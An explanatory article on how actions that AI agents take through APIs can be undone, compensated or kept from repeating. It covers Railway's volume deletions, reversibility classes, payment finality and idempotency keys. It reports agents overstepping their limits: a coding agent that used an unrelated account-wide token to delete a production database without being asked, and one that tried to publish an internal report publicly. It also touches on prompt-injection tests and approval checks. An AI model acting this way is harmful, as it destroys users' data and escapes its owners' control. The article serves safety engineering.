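# Undo and compensation endpoints: letting AI agents reverse what they do through software APIs

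## What does it mean to undo an API call, and why do agents need it?

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of operations that a service offers to other software. Each operation, such as creating an invoice or deleting a disk, is called an endpoint. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and make API calls by itself to carry out a task. Many of these calls take effect at once. Undoing a call means removing or offsetting its effect afterwards, and whether anyone can do so depends largely on the provider, the company or body that runs the service. Some providers keep deleted data for a time or offer a second endpoint that reverses the first, while others do neither. Akamai's *Delete a volume*, a documentation page for a cloud hosting API, warns that the deletion "cannot be undone".

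### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The database was hosted by Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. According to Crane, the agent was running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a persistent disk, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

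The agent needed a credential for this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It was an API token, a secret string that authorizes calls, and Crane had created it to add and remove web domains. However, the token had account-wide scope. Railway's *Public API*, the company's developer documentation, describes this scope as the broadest available, permitting any action open to the user across all of the user's workspaces. The agent sent a single request containing the operation volumeDelete and the identifier of the volume that held the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

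The deletion cascaded to the volume's backups, and Crane concluded that they were gone too. This matched the warning in Railway's *Backups* documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. More than 30 hours after the call, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything.

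On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, staff member Abdelwahab writes that the cascade had made the backups look unavailable in the user interface, and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who never set up their own backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the engineers used, though the offsite backups are the obvious candidate.

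### Forty-eight hours in the dashboard, none in the API

A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, would have had 48 hours to restore it. Railway had built this undo window, the period during which someone can still withdraw or reverse an action, for people who click on the wrong thing. In March 2025 it began holding deleted projects for 48 hours, after what Railway (2025) described as frequent pleas from customers who had removed one by mistake. It extended the hold to volumes in August, when Railway (2025) promised that customers could restore them "with a single click". The volumeDelete API call had no such protection for another eight months.

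Railway's dashboard used the same API as outside callers, according to the company's documentation. But in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's customer forum, a staff member told the user sungkhum that dashboard deletions followed a path with a grace period, whereas the PocketOS agent had called an operation without one.

Abdelwahab calls that operation a legacy endpoint, but Railway's support staff had recently treated its behaviour as normal and documented. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, after using volumeDelete on the wrong one of two volumes and losing production data. A Railway employee answered that the call deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48 hours covered only deletions in the dashboard. The thread records no recovery. If Railway keeps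 offsite copies for every customer, one of this volume may well have existed. The two customers made the same call and got different results, and the publicity around the PocketOS case may well have contributed to the difference. The deletion route could also work in a customer's favour. In the same month, thwu1 (2026) reported that an agent had deleted an entire Railway project, and learned from another forum member that an e-mail titled "Scheduled Volume Deletion" offered a way to restore the database volumes.

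Railway closed the gap within days. Its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the API now soft-deletes volumes, which means that Railway marks them as deleted but keeps the data recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that the company now also delays deleting backups, and that it would rethink the page where customers create tokens, because the easiest way to create one there gave it more access than the work required.

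The documented way to restore a volume is through a link that Railway e-mails to the workspace's administrators. Neither Railway's list of command-line volume commands nor its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* includes an operation that cancels a pending deletion, and a copy of the latter saved after the fix still described deletion as permanent. An agent can therefore start the 48-hour period before deletion through the API, but a person with access to an administrator's e-mail has to cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab's claim that "instant undo" now exists in the API overstates the change.

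This has caused trouble for customers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes receiving only a confirmation from the API, seeing the volume still listed, and repeating the deletion until support explained the retention period. meirelon noted that a reply mentioning the 48 hours would have settled the matter at the first attempt instead of the fifth. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a customer who tried to rescue a volume from the command line in July 2026, found it frozen, and lost the data, though only from a development system. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 had a live website running on a volume that Railway was due to destroy on 12 August, and support again pointed to the e-mailed link. The person who answered muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss* said that deleting a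 volume starts the grace period but wiping its contents does not.

### Tools, MCP and side effects

A call that only reads data, such as one that lists the volumes in a project, does not need an undo. A call that writes may have an external side effect, which is a change outside the agent's own memory and workspace, such as a payment, a message in somebody's inbox or a deleted disk. Railway's API documentation makes the same distinction using the terms of GraphQL, the API's query language. Queries have no side effects and are safe to repeat, while mutations, such as volumeDelete, change something.

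An agent makes its calls through tools, which are operations that someone has made available to it. A tool usually wraps a single endpoint, so an agent whose only tool reads invoices can do nothing else. Some tools are much more general. Coding agents commonly have access to a command line, from which they can send any request to any API for which they hold a token. The PocketOS agent used the command line to run curl, a standard program for sending web requests, so no one at PocketOS or Railway had to give it a tool for deleting volumes.

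Many services now describe their tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. In Railway's documentation, a host application such as Cursor contains clients, each of which connects to one MCP server that exposes tools. Railway's own server has tools that back up a service, restore a backup and return a database to an earlier point in time. It also marks destructive tools, and a client that supports this marking asks the user to confirm before running them. This safeguard depends on the client and on the agent using the MCP server, which the PocketOS agent did not. Abdelwahab argues that an agent confined to a fixed set of tools cannot "go rogue". That is a fair argument for a fixed set, provided the agent doesn't also have access to a command line or a stray token.

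### Four things people call undo

People use "undo" to mean at least four different operations. It helps to distinguish them because a service may support only one.

The easiest way to undo an action is to cancel it before it takes effect. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project in a staged list and applies them only when the user deploys them. A user who sees that the list includes the removal of a database can discard that item, and the database keeps running without interruption. Cancelling leaves nothing to clean up, but the provider must put a delay or an approval step between the request and its effect.

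Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. Amazon's cloud service has a Recycle Bin for disk volumes, and AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* gives a command that restores a deleted volume for immediate use. Software can run that command without a person opening a website. According to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, a deleted volume is lost permanently unless the customer had already set a retention rule that covered it. Railway's 48-hour hold falls between restoring and cancelling, because the volume freezes immediately but its data is destroyed later.

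It matters that an undo restores the exact state that existed before the action. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, it recovered an older version of the database than the one the agent had deleted. Customers who had signed up in the meantime were missing from PocketOS's records, which no longer matched those of the payment company Stripe. Stripe still held these customers' accounts and went on billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks.

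Suppose PocketOS had then refunded one of those customers. The refund would be a compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The customer would have the money back, but the charge and the refund would both stay on the statement, and the payment company might keep a fee. The differences that remain after a compensation are its residue. Compensation is usually the best anyone can offer for a payment that has gone through, because the bank and the merchant have already recorded it in their books.

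Developers of agents often use "undo" in another sense, to mean rewinding the agent's own memory or files. In June 2026 Railway added checkpoints to its sandboxes, which are isolated workspaces where an agent can run. Agent Skills' *Use Railway*, a copy of instructions written for agents, covers requests to save a sandbox's state and restore it later. A checkpoint works very well when an agent has damaged the code in its sandbox. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose volume was on Railway's servers, outside the agent's workspace. Rewinding can make matters worse in such a case, because an agent that no longer remembers a call may well repeat it.

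### Why agents widen the gap

According to Abdelwahab's summary, Railway designed its API to run any operation that an authenticated program calls. Deployment scripts depend on this. A developer who writes volumeDelete into a script has already decided which volume to delete, and a colleague can read the line before it runs. An agent decides while it works, based on its own interpretation of the task. In the PocketOS case, the agent apparently assumed that the volume belonged only to staging. This comes from the explanation it gave when Crane questioned it afterwards. A language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the call the agent made.

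The safeguards that might have caught the error were built for dashboards, which ask people to confirm a deletion, show them the name of what they are about to delete, and keep the deleted item for a while. Providers added these features because people click on the wrong thing. Agents mostly work through the API or a command line, where a provider may never have built an equivalent because it assumed that callers had read the documentation.

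The faster an agent acts, the less time anyone has to step in. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A script could have deleted them as fast, but with an agent there may be no script to review beforehand, and a user watching the screen has perhaps a minute and a half to understand what is happening.

I think the missing undo was a defect for everybody, and that agents will run into such defects far more often because they make more calls with less supervision. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April described deleting it personally and mentioned no agent. Abdelwahab also claims that people stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on and make things worse, but gives no data. Railway has an obvious interest in treating the problem as special to agents, since unpredictable agents are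 a less embarrassing explanation for the company than a missing safety feature.

Prevention can stop some mistakes, but only some form of undo helps with a mistake that falls within the agent's permissions. Most of what Crane demanded after the incident was preventive, including confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself and tokens limited to particular operations. A narrower token would have stopped this deletion. Railway's tokens can be limited to a workspace or to one environment of a project, but an answer to dimau in a later forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, confirms that the company offers no read-only token. Written instructions are weaker still. PocketOS's agent was working under rules that forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway has gone further for one command, which deletes files inside a volume and does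 not run when an AI agent calls it. That works, but it also makes the agent useless for that job. An agent whose task includes deleting old staging volumes must have permission to delete volumes, and sooner or later it will pick the wrong one.

Often only the provider can undo an API call. PocketOS had a valid token and good reason to act, but neither it nor its agent had access to Railway's disks or offsite copies. Customers can rely less on the provider by keeping copies elsewhere, with mixed results. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data. Backups also can't reverse a payment or recall a message that has already gone out. For those, the customer can use only the operations that the payment company or mail service chooses to offer.

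## Which actions can be undone, and which cannot?

Whether an action can be undone depends on what the call changed, who is trying to reverse it, and what other people have done since. An operation's name is a poor guide. For eight months, Railway's customers could restore a volume they had deleted in the dashboard but not one they had deleted through the API. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes classifying tools in advance on a scale from R0, for calls that change nothing, to R4, for calls that nobody can undo. A program then looks up the class of each call an agent proposes and decides whether a person has to approve it first.

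### The five reversibility classes

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | The agent acts alone |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outside observers | Editing a private file after saving a copy | The agent acts, then notifies someone |
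| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which a later command can remove | The agent asks, or draws on a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to an account | The agent asks every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Sending a document to someone outside the organization | The agent never acts alone |

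R1 corresponds to restoration and R2 to compensation. An action doesn't qualify as R2 just because a refund or delete operation exists, since that operation may leave some of the consequences in place. R3 covers recoveries that need another person, and all changes to access, credentials or availability, even those that are easy to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this class combines two different ideas.

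A call with several effects gets the class of its most serious effect. The details of a call can lower its class. For example, previewing an edit to a file counts as less serious than making it. If the program doesn't recognize a call, it assigns it R4.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call. The person or agent undoing the action must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

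The PocketOS deletion met only the first condition. Railway had a usable copy of the data, but neither the agent nor Crane could restore it. By Saturday morning the rental businesses were already working around the missing bookings, and recovering the database did not undo that work.

The second condition means that the same call can belong to different classes depending on who is trying to undo it. Under Railway's current 48-hour hold, an administrator can restore a deleted volume through the e-mailed link, so the deletion is potentially R1 for the administrator. The agent that deleted the volume can't restore it, so for the agent the deletion is R3. Similarly, an audit log may record a setting's previous value, but it doesn't give the reader permission to restore that value.

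The third condition is the hardest to apply, because many changes in office software send notifications. If each of these counted as disclosure, editing a shared calendar would be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi therefore ignore incidental notifications and classify a calendar edit by whether the calendar itself is recoverable. This keeps the scale usable but probably overstates how reversible some changes are, since restoring the calendar does not restore a train ticket that a colleague cancelled after reading the notification.

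### How many tools fall into each class?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their scale to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They labelled 333 tools (62.1%) R0, meaning they only read, 31 (5.8%) R1, 18 (3.4%) R2, 39 (7.3%) R3 and 115 (21.5%) R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in R4, and fewer than a quarter are in R1 or R2, the classes where restoration or practical compensation should be possible.

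These figures count tools, some of which agents may rarely use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at calls instead. The company had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, such as an e-mail to a customer. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and although Claude considered the context around each call, the study could not follow how calls combined into longer sequences, so the true share could well be different. Even at that average rate, an agent that makes a hundred calls each working day takes about four irreversible actions a week.

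The labels on the 536 tools are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with AI assistance. Sufi checked the labels of 150 tools, chosen so that every class was well represented. Sufi rated the first nine interactively, explaining each rating, then approved in batches the ratings an AI had proposed for another 139. The remaining two, both Stripe tools, had too little evidence to rate. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower.

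Sufi's ratings matched the draft for 51% of tools overall, but the rate differed widely between classes. They agreed for 28 of the 34 tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in the three classes between. Sufi kept the R1 label for only one of the 31 tools that had it. Because R0 tools are far more common in the full collection than in the sample, weighting the results to match the collection would raise the overall agreement to about 74%. That higher figure would mostly reflect how easy it is to recognize a tool that only reads. The draft and the review usually disagreed on the harder question of whether someone can reverse a given change.

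This review cannot establish how accurate the labels are. The only reviewer was a co-author who saw the AI's suggestions before deciding. AI also helped write the drafts, so even a match may only mean that both made the same mistake. At least one suggestion was plainly wrong, rating a browser search tool R0 even though it can write its results to a file. The review does show where the definitions need work. Much of the disagreement was over whether to count outside observers and who is supposed to carry out the recovery.

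Two other checks are of limited help. The classifying program gave the expected answer in all 738 tests of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules. Waghmare and Sufi also compared their labels with the hints that MCP servers supply about their own tools. The labels and hints differed for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, partly because MCP has no hint for compensation.

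### When a successful restore destroys other work

A label such as R1 is a prediction that a particular recovery will work, and Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these predictions. In the file experiment, they made an edit as an agent might, sometimes followed it with an edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's change. They repeated each case with four versions of the file.

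Restoring a saved snapshot of the whole file worked whenever nobody had edited the file after the agent did. When a colleague had edited a different paragraph in the meantime, restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work in all four versions. The restored file exactly matched its state before the agent's edit, so a test that compared only those two states would have recorded a success.

A more cautious procedure restored the snapshot only if the file was unchanged since the agent's edit. This protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge, which uses the saved original to identify the agent's changes and removes only those, worked best. It kept the colleague's paragraph and removed the agent's edit in every version. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged.

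The same problem appeared in Git, which developers use to record versions of their code. Each recorded version is a commit, and a command called a soft reset can undo the latest one without changing the files on disk. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a contributor had since added another commit, the reset removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, because it goes back one step from the branch's current position. An undo operation therefore has to identify the action it is meant to reverse. The reset also lost the markers Git keeps during an unfinished merge, even though the draft label described committing as restorable.

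In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the database to its earlier state, except that an empty internal table remained if the deleted table used automatic numbering. Waghmare and Sufi therefore count the deletion as compensation. If somebody had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too. Changes to existing rows were harder to undo. The tool made each change permanent before it returned, so the database's rollback command could no longer reverse it. Someone who had saved the old value could write it back, and a condition on that update kept it from overwriting newer changes.

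In the last experiment, Waghmare and Sufi tested whether unsaved text that a user or agent has typed into a web page survives closing the tab and reopening it with the browser's own restore function. Text in plain text boxes was fully restored in Chromium and Firefox but lost in Safari, and text in a formatted text editor was lost in all three. When the page itself saved every keystroke, the draft always survived. The browsers were not set up identically, so the difference may not be due to the browsers alone, but closing a tab clearly has no single reversibility class.

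*Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes giving each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the tools available and is supposed to be known before the agent starts. A ratio calculated in advance can at best be an estimate, because in the experiments with Git and the browsers, the same tool's actions could be undone in some cases but not others, depending on an unfinished merge, a later commit or how a web page stored its text.

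The recovery tests were small, with 48 observations for files and 32 for Git and SQLite, all on made-up data. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims, so the results don't measure how often recovery fails in practice. They also made the later edits one after another and didn't test writing to a file during recovery, which could easily happen on a busy service.

### Disclosure, messages, physical effects and reliance

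In all of these experiments, the mistake affected only a computer that the experimenters controlled. Some effects extend beyond the provider's systems, and a reversal endpoint can't undo them.

Disclosing information is the clearest example of an action that can't be reliably undone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company, in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check stopped it. Claude could have deleted the report a minute after publishing it, but nobody could have been sure that no one had copied it. The damage from a leak can sometimes still be repaired. The owner of a leaked password can change it, which makes the copy useless, but there is no equivalent fix for a leaked medical record.

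Message recall has the same limitation. A chat service can delete a message from its own servers and its users' screens, but an e-mail that has reached another company's server is usually beyond the sender's control. Either way, anyone who has read the message or its notification still knows what it contained. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify the intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even where the service lets the sender delete the message afterwards. A mail service can avoid the problem by holding messages for a while so that the sender can cancel them, but this prevents delivery rather than undoing it.

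*Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a recovery system for agents that work through graphical interfaces, takes a different view. It sorts actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones, and treats a mistaken notification as compensatable because the agent can send a cancellation. Each view fits a different kind of message. If an agent announces the wrong time for a meeting, a prompt correction may repair everything, since the harm comes from a false belief. If it sends salary figures to the whole company, people have learned accurate information that they shouldn't have, and a second message will only draw attention to it.

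Physical effects can also outlast a reversal. The groups of calls that Anthropic rated as relatively risky included instructions to move metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory. The company could not tell whether these calls controlled real equipment or a simulation. Real equipment could presumably move an intact container back, but no command could undo a fire that the first move had started.

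Reversal is also difficult because people rely on what an agent has done. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) criticizes an earlier design for reversible payments that let the sender take money back at any time within 30 days. In the paper's example, Bob could pay Alice for a service, wait until she had done the work, and reverse the payment on day 28. Alice could not take back her work. Reversing an honest mistake can also cause harm. An agent may be able to cancel an order it placed by accident, but the supplier may already have turned down another customer. Reliance generally grows with time, so an early reversal does less harm than a late one.

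### Payments that are final by design

Some payments are irreversible by design. In the United States, banks can send instant payments through FedNow, which the Federal Reserve runs, or RTP, which belongs to The Clearing House. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* lists payments on both networks as irrevocable, with a limit of $10 million per transaction as of September 2025. If an agent sends such a payment to the wrong account, the agent's owner can ask the recipient to send the money back as a new payment, but the recipient has to agree.

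Some payments are irrevocable so that the recipient can trust the money. A seller can hand over the goods immediately, without wondering whether the buyer will take the payment back. The Atlanta Fed (2023) describes finality and certainty as benefits of irrevocability, and quotes The Clearing House calling immediate, final settlement "the key element of real-time payments". When the Federal Reserve wrote its rules for FedNow, consumer associations and some academics objected that the law did not sufficiently protect consumers who use instant payments, according to the Federal Register (2022).

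Transfers on blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, are even harder to reverse because there is usually no bank that could intervene. In February 2026, after its session had reset, an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave a stranger on X all of its holdings in one cryptocurrency, worth about $441,000. The stranger had asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to the agent misreading the request and names the irreversibility of blockchain transfers as part of the risk. Businesses that use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, face the same problem. PYMNTS's *Getting Money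 Back Could Be Stablecoins’ Next Big Selling Point* (2026) warns that a company that pays the wrong wallet may have no clear way to recover the money.

### Reversible tokens

Wang and colleagues proposed ERC-20R, which makes such transfers reversible for a limited time. It extends ERC-20, the standard that most tokens on the Ethereum blockchain follow. After a disputed transfer, the sender has a few days to submit evidence and a deposit. A randomly chosen panel of judges then decides within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens. If the judges refuse, the sender loses the deposit. If they agree, they later hold a trial, which may take weeks or months. If the sender wins, a program on the blockchain returns the frozen tokens.

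The recipient may pass the tokens on before the judges act, so the contract has to trace them. Suppose a thief takes 100 tokens, keeps 50 and sends 25 to each of two other accounts. If those accounts still hold the tokens, the contract freezes 50 in the thief's account and 25 in each of the others. Wang and colleagues prove that their method freezes exactly the disputed amount if nobody has destroyed tokens in the meantime and no earlier freezes are in force. They also prove that an account is not held responsible for tokens that its payer received only after paying it. However, one of the frozen accounts may belong to an honest exchange, and in the version for unique digital items, an honest buyer of a stolen item loses it.

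It is unclear how much this would help the owner of an agent that makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues mention both theft and accidental losses, such as the $36 million that a blockchain project called JUNO sent to a mistyped address in 2022. Yet a freeze request must include evidence of an unauthorized transfer. Lobstar Wilde controlled its own wallet, and the recipient had openly asked for money, though far less than the agent sent. The judges would have to decide whether an agent's misunderstanding makes a transfer unauthorized.

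The main objection to reversible tokens is that they weaken finality, which makes a payment useful to the recipient. A trader who gives an ordinary token for a reversible one that the other party only recently received may have to give the reversible token back. If the dispute window is four days, a careful trader would therefore wait four days before completing the exchange. Two reversible tokens can be exchanged immediately, because if one side reverses its half, the other can do the same. In 2022, Wang and colleagues called reversibility "viral" because they expected this to encourage other tokens to become reversible too.

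A year later, Wang, Wang and colleagues were less optimistic. In *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023), they argue that exchanges and lending services on the blockchain will probably refuse tokens that can still be clawed back, because their software can't handle money disappearing from a pool. The same services would have good reason to pay out in reversible tokens, which protect them if a hacker empties their accounts. An honest customer would then receive tokens that no service accepts for the next 24 hours.

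The proposed solution is a pool that buys reversible tokens at a discount. The price for one token is *r* = *R* × min(1, (*s*/*v*)/*κ*). Independent assessors set the rate *R* according to the risk of a clawback, so a 5% risk might give 0.95. The pool holds *v* tokens, of which *s* are safe from reversal, and *κ* is the share of safe tokens below which the price starts to fall. If *κ* is 0.5 and only 40% of the pool is safe, the customer receives 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 cents on the dollar. In exchange for the discount, the customer gets immediate finality, and the pool's investors take over the risk that the original sender will demand the tokens back.

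Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, has explored a less ambitious approach. Its *Refund Protocol* holds a payment in escrow for a set period, during which an arbiter can order a refund. Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, has also raised the possibility of reversing payments in cases of fraud. Protos' *Circle rarely freezes stolen funds but wants reversible transactions* objects that this would undermine the point of stablecoins. But according to Unlock Blockchain, Circle's Arc network would not roll back transactions on the blockchain, and Tarbert said all parties would have to agree to any reversal. A sender therefore could not recover a payment this way if the recipient refused.

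Circle opened its Arc blockchain to financial institutions in September 2026 (Lucy, 2026, *Circle publicly releases Arc blockchain to institutions*). In October its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a plan for AI and human arbitrators to settle disputes over agents' paid work. He did not present it as an existing service, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*. The arbitrators would decide whether to release a payment, so the plan also relies on holding the money until the dispute is settled.

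### What is left when there is no undo

After an irreversible action, the people responsible for the agent can still correct false information and pay for losses. A correction works only to the extent that it reaches the people who saw the original. Payment makes up for financial losses if the parties can agree on an amount and someone can pay it. Fortune (2026) describes a standard, proposed by researchers, for financial protection when an agent's transaction fails. The researchers concede that the bottleneck is estimating how often agents will fail and how much the failures will cost.

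Limits set in advance reduce losses. Circle's tools for agents, for example, let the owner cap what a wallet can spend. A cap close to the 4 SOL the stranger had requested would have made Lobstar Wilde's mistake trivial. Spending limits don't help with disclosure, where a single message may do all the damage. The nearest equivalent is to let an agent send data only to a list of addresses its owner has approved.

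The most general safeguard is to have a person approve the action first. In October, Circle and a company called Proof planned a demonstration in which an agent can pay only after the buyer has signed an approval. Approving a single purchase takes little effort, but the work grows when an agent makes many calls that each need approval.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many approvals their classes would require by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They counted each call that would have needed approval under a given policy. The runs came from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, two collections of test tasks in areas such as banking, travel and customer service. Of these runs, 1,209 were ordinary. In the other 949, the experimenters had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read, an attack known as prompt injection.

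Asking before every call that writes something would have produced 1,895 requests in the ordinary runs. The paper's policy produced 1,904, or about 1.6 per run, so it saved no work. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving a copy of private files before changing them, so that the changes would count as restorable, removed one request from the ordinary runs.

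The policy did better against attacks. Of the 47 attacks that succeeded in the injected runs, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful call in 29. Their policy would have asked a person before all 29 calls, and the simple policy before 18. The entire difference came from treating a web visit as a possible leak once the agent has read data, since an agent can pass information to a website through the address it requests. When they treated web visits as ordinary reading, the figure fell to 18. The result therefore supports watching where an agent sends data more than it supports the five classes. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the call or what the agent would have tried next.

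People probably would not refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 97% of its requests. Most of these are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

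An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making that check the default in its own product, and testers working on an artificial project may be less careful than developers protecting their own data. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. The automatic check also let through about one in nine, which is a high rate for actions that nobody can reverse.

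People seem to pay more attention when a request gives them something substantial to judge. The same users who reject 3% of individual requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests asking less often, and only before irreversible actions. In the replay, a policy that asked only before high-severity actions would have made 43% fewer requests in the ordinary runs than Waghmare and Sufi's policy, but it would have asked before only nine of the 29 harmful calls.

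## How do idempotency keys stop an action, or its reversal, from happening twice?

Retrying a failed request is normally good practice, but an agent that retries a payment may charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, describes an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. It sends the same request again, and the service charges another $1,200.

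This is a lost acknowledgement, meaning the call took effect but the caller never received the confirmation. The agent would have seen the same timeout if the request had been lost, and then retrying would have been right. The request could also still be in a queue at the provider, about to take effect. Until a reply arrives, the agent can't tell these cases apart.

An idempotency key is a unique value that the caller sends with a request and repeats with every retry. If the caller retries a renewal charge with the same key, the service recognizes the key and returns the result of the first charge instead of charging the customer's card again.

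### A refund can also go through twice

Suppose the customer moves to a cheaper plan and the agent refunds $300 of the $1,200. If the confirmation is lost and the agent repeats the call, the customer may receive $600. A full refund is safer if the provider ties it to the original charge, because after the first refund there is nothing left to return. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests agents on a simulated billing service in which repeating a refund has no further effect. Duplicate refunds are also easy to overlook. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites an earlier experiment which found that the automatic scoring in τ²-bench accepts a run that refunds twice.

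A refund is a new action and needs its own key. An agent can't reuse the charge's key, because Stripe returns an error when a request reuses a key with a different endpoint or parameters.

The agent's choice is harder if it wants to cancel the renewal straight after the timeout, because there may be no charge to refund. Repeating the original request with the same key would show whether the charge succeeded, but it would also create the charge if the first request never arrived. The agent could then refund it, but the refund would leave some residue. Listing the customer's charges is better, though an empty list doesn't rule out a later charge while the first request may still be on its way. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for companies' agents, therefore requires authoritative evidence that an action took effect before anyone compensates for it, as well as protection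 against effects that arrive late. The authenticated queries that would supply this evidence in production are still future work.

### What idempotence means

In mathematics, an operation *f* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), so applying it again changes nothing. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not.

Web APIs mostly use HTTP, in which every request names a method. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) summarizes which methods the HTTP standard defines as idempotent. These include GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which only ask for information, as well as PUT, which replaces something with the content supplied, and DELETE. POST, which typically creates something new, and PATCH, which changes part of something, are not idempotent. A renewal charge is normally a POST request.

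The definition covers only the intended effect on the server. A second DELETE may well return an error because there is nothing left to delete, and the server will log both requests, but the result is the same as after one. Idempotence doesn't make an action reversible, since a deletion can be both idempotent and permanent. An idempotent request also isn't always safe to repeat later. If an agent sets a price with PUT, a colleague corrects it, and the agent then retries the request, it overwrites the correction.

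Clients of a GraphQL API such as Railway's commonly send both queries and mutations as POST requests, so the HTTP method is little help in telling which operations they can repeat. They have to learn this from the documentation.

### Why checking first is not enough

Before retrying, an agent could list the customer's charges and send the renewal again only if the charge wasn't there. If the list is up to date, this works when only the acknowledgement was lost, but it fails when the first request is slow and goes through after the check.

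Li proves that checking whether a request took effect cannot solve this on its own. Suppose a request to charge a customer has no key and times out at time *t*₀. In one case it never takes effect, and in the other it takes effect after a further delay *δ*. The agent's reads may also be out of date by up to *λ*. If the agent always completes the task within time *T* in the first case, it must resend the request during that time, because nothing else will produce the charge. When *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the agent has seen the same things in both cases by then, so it also resends the request in the second case and the customer pays twice.

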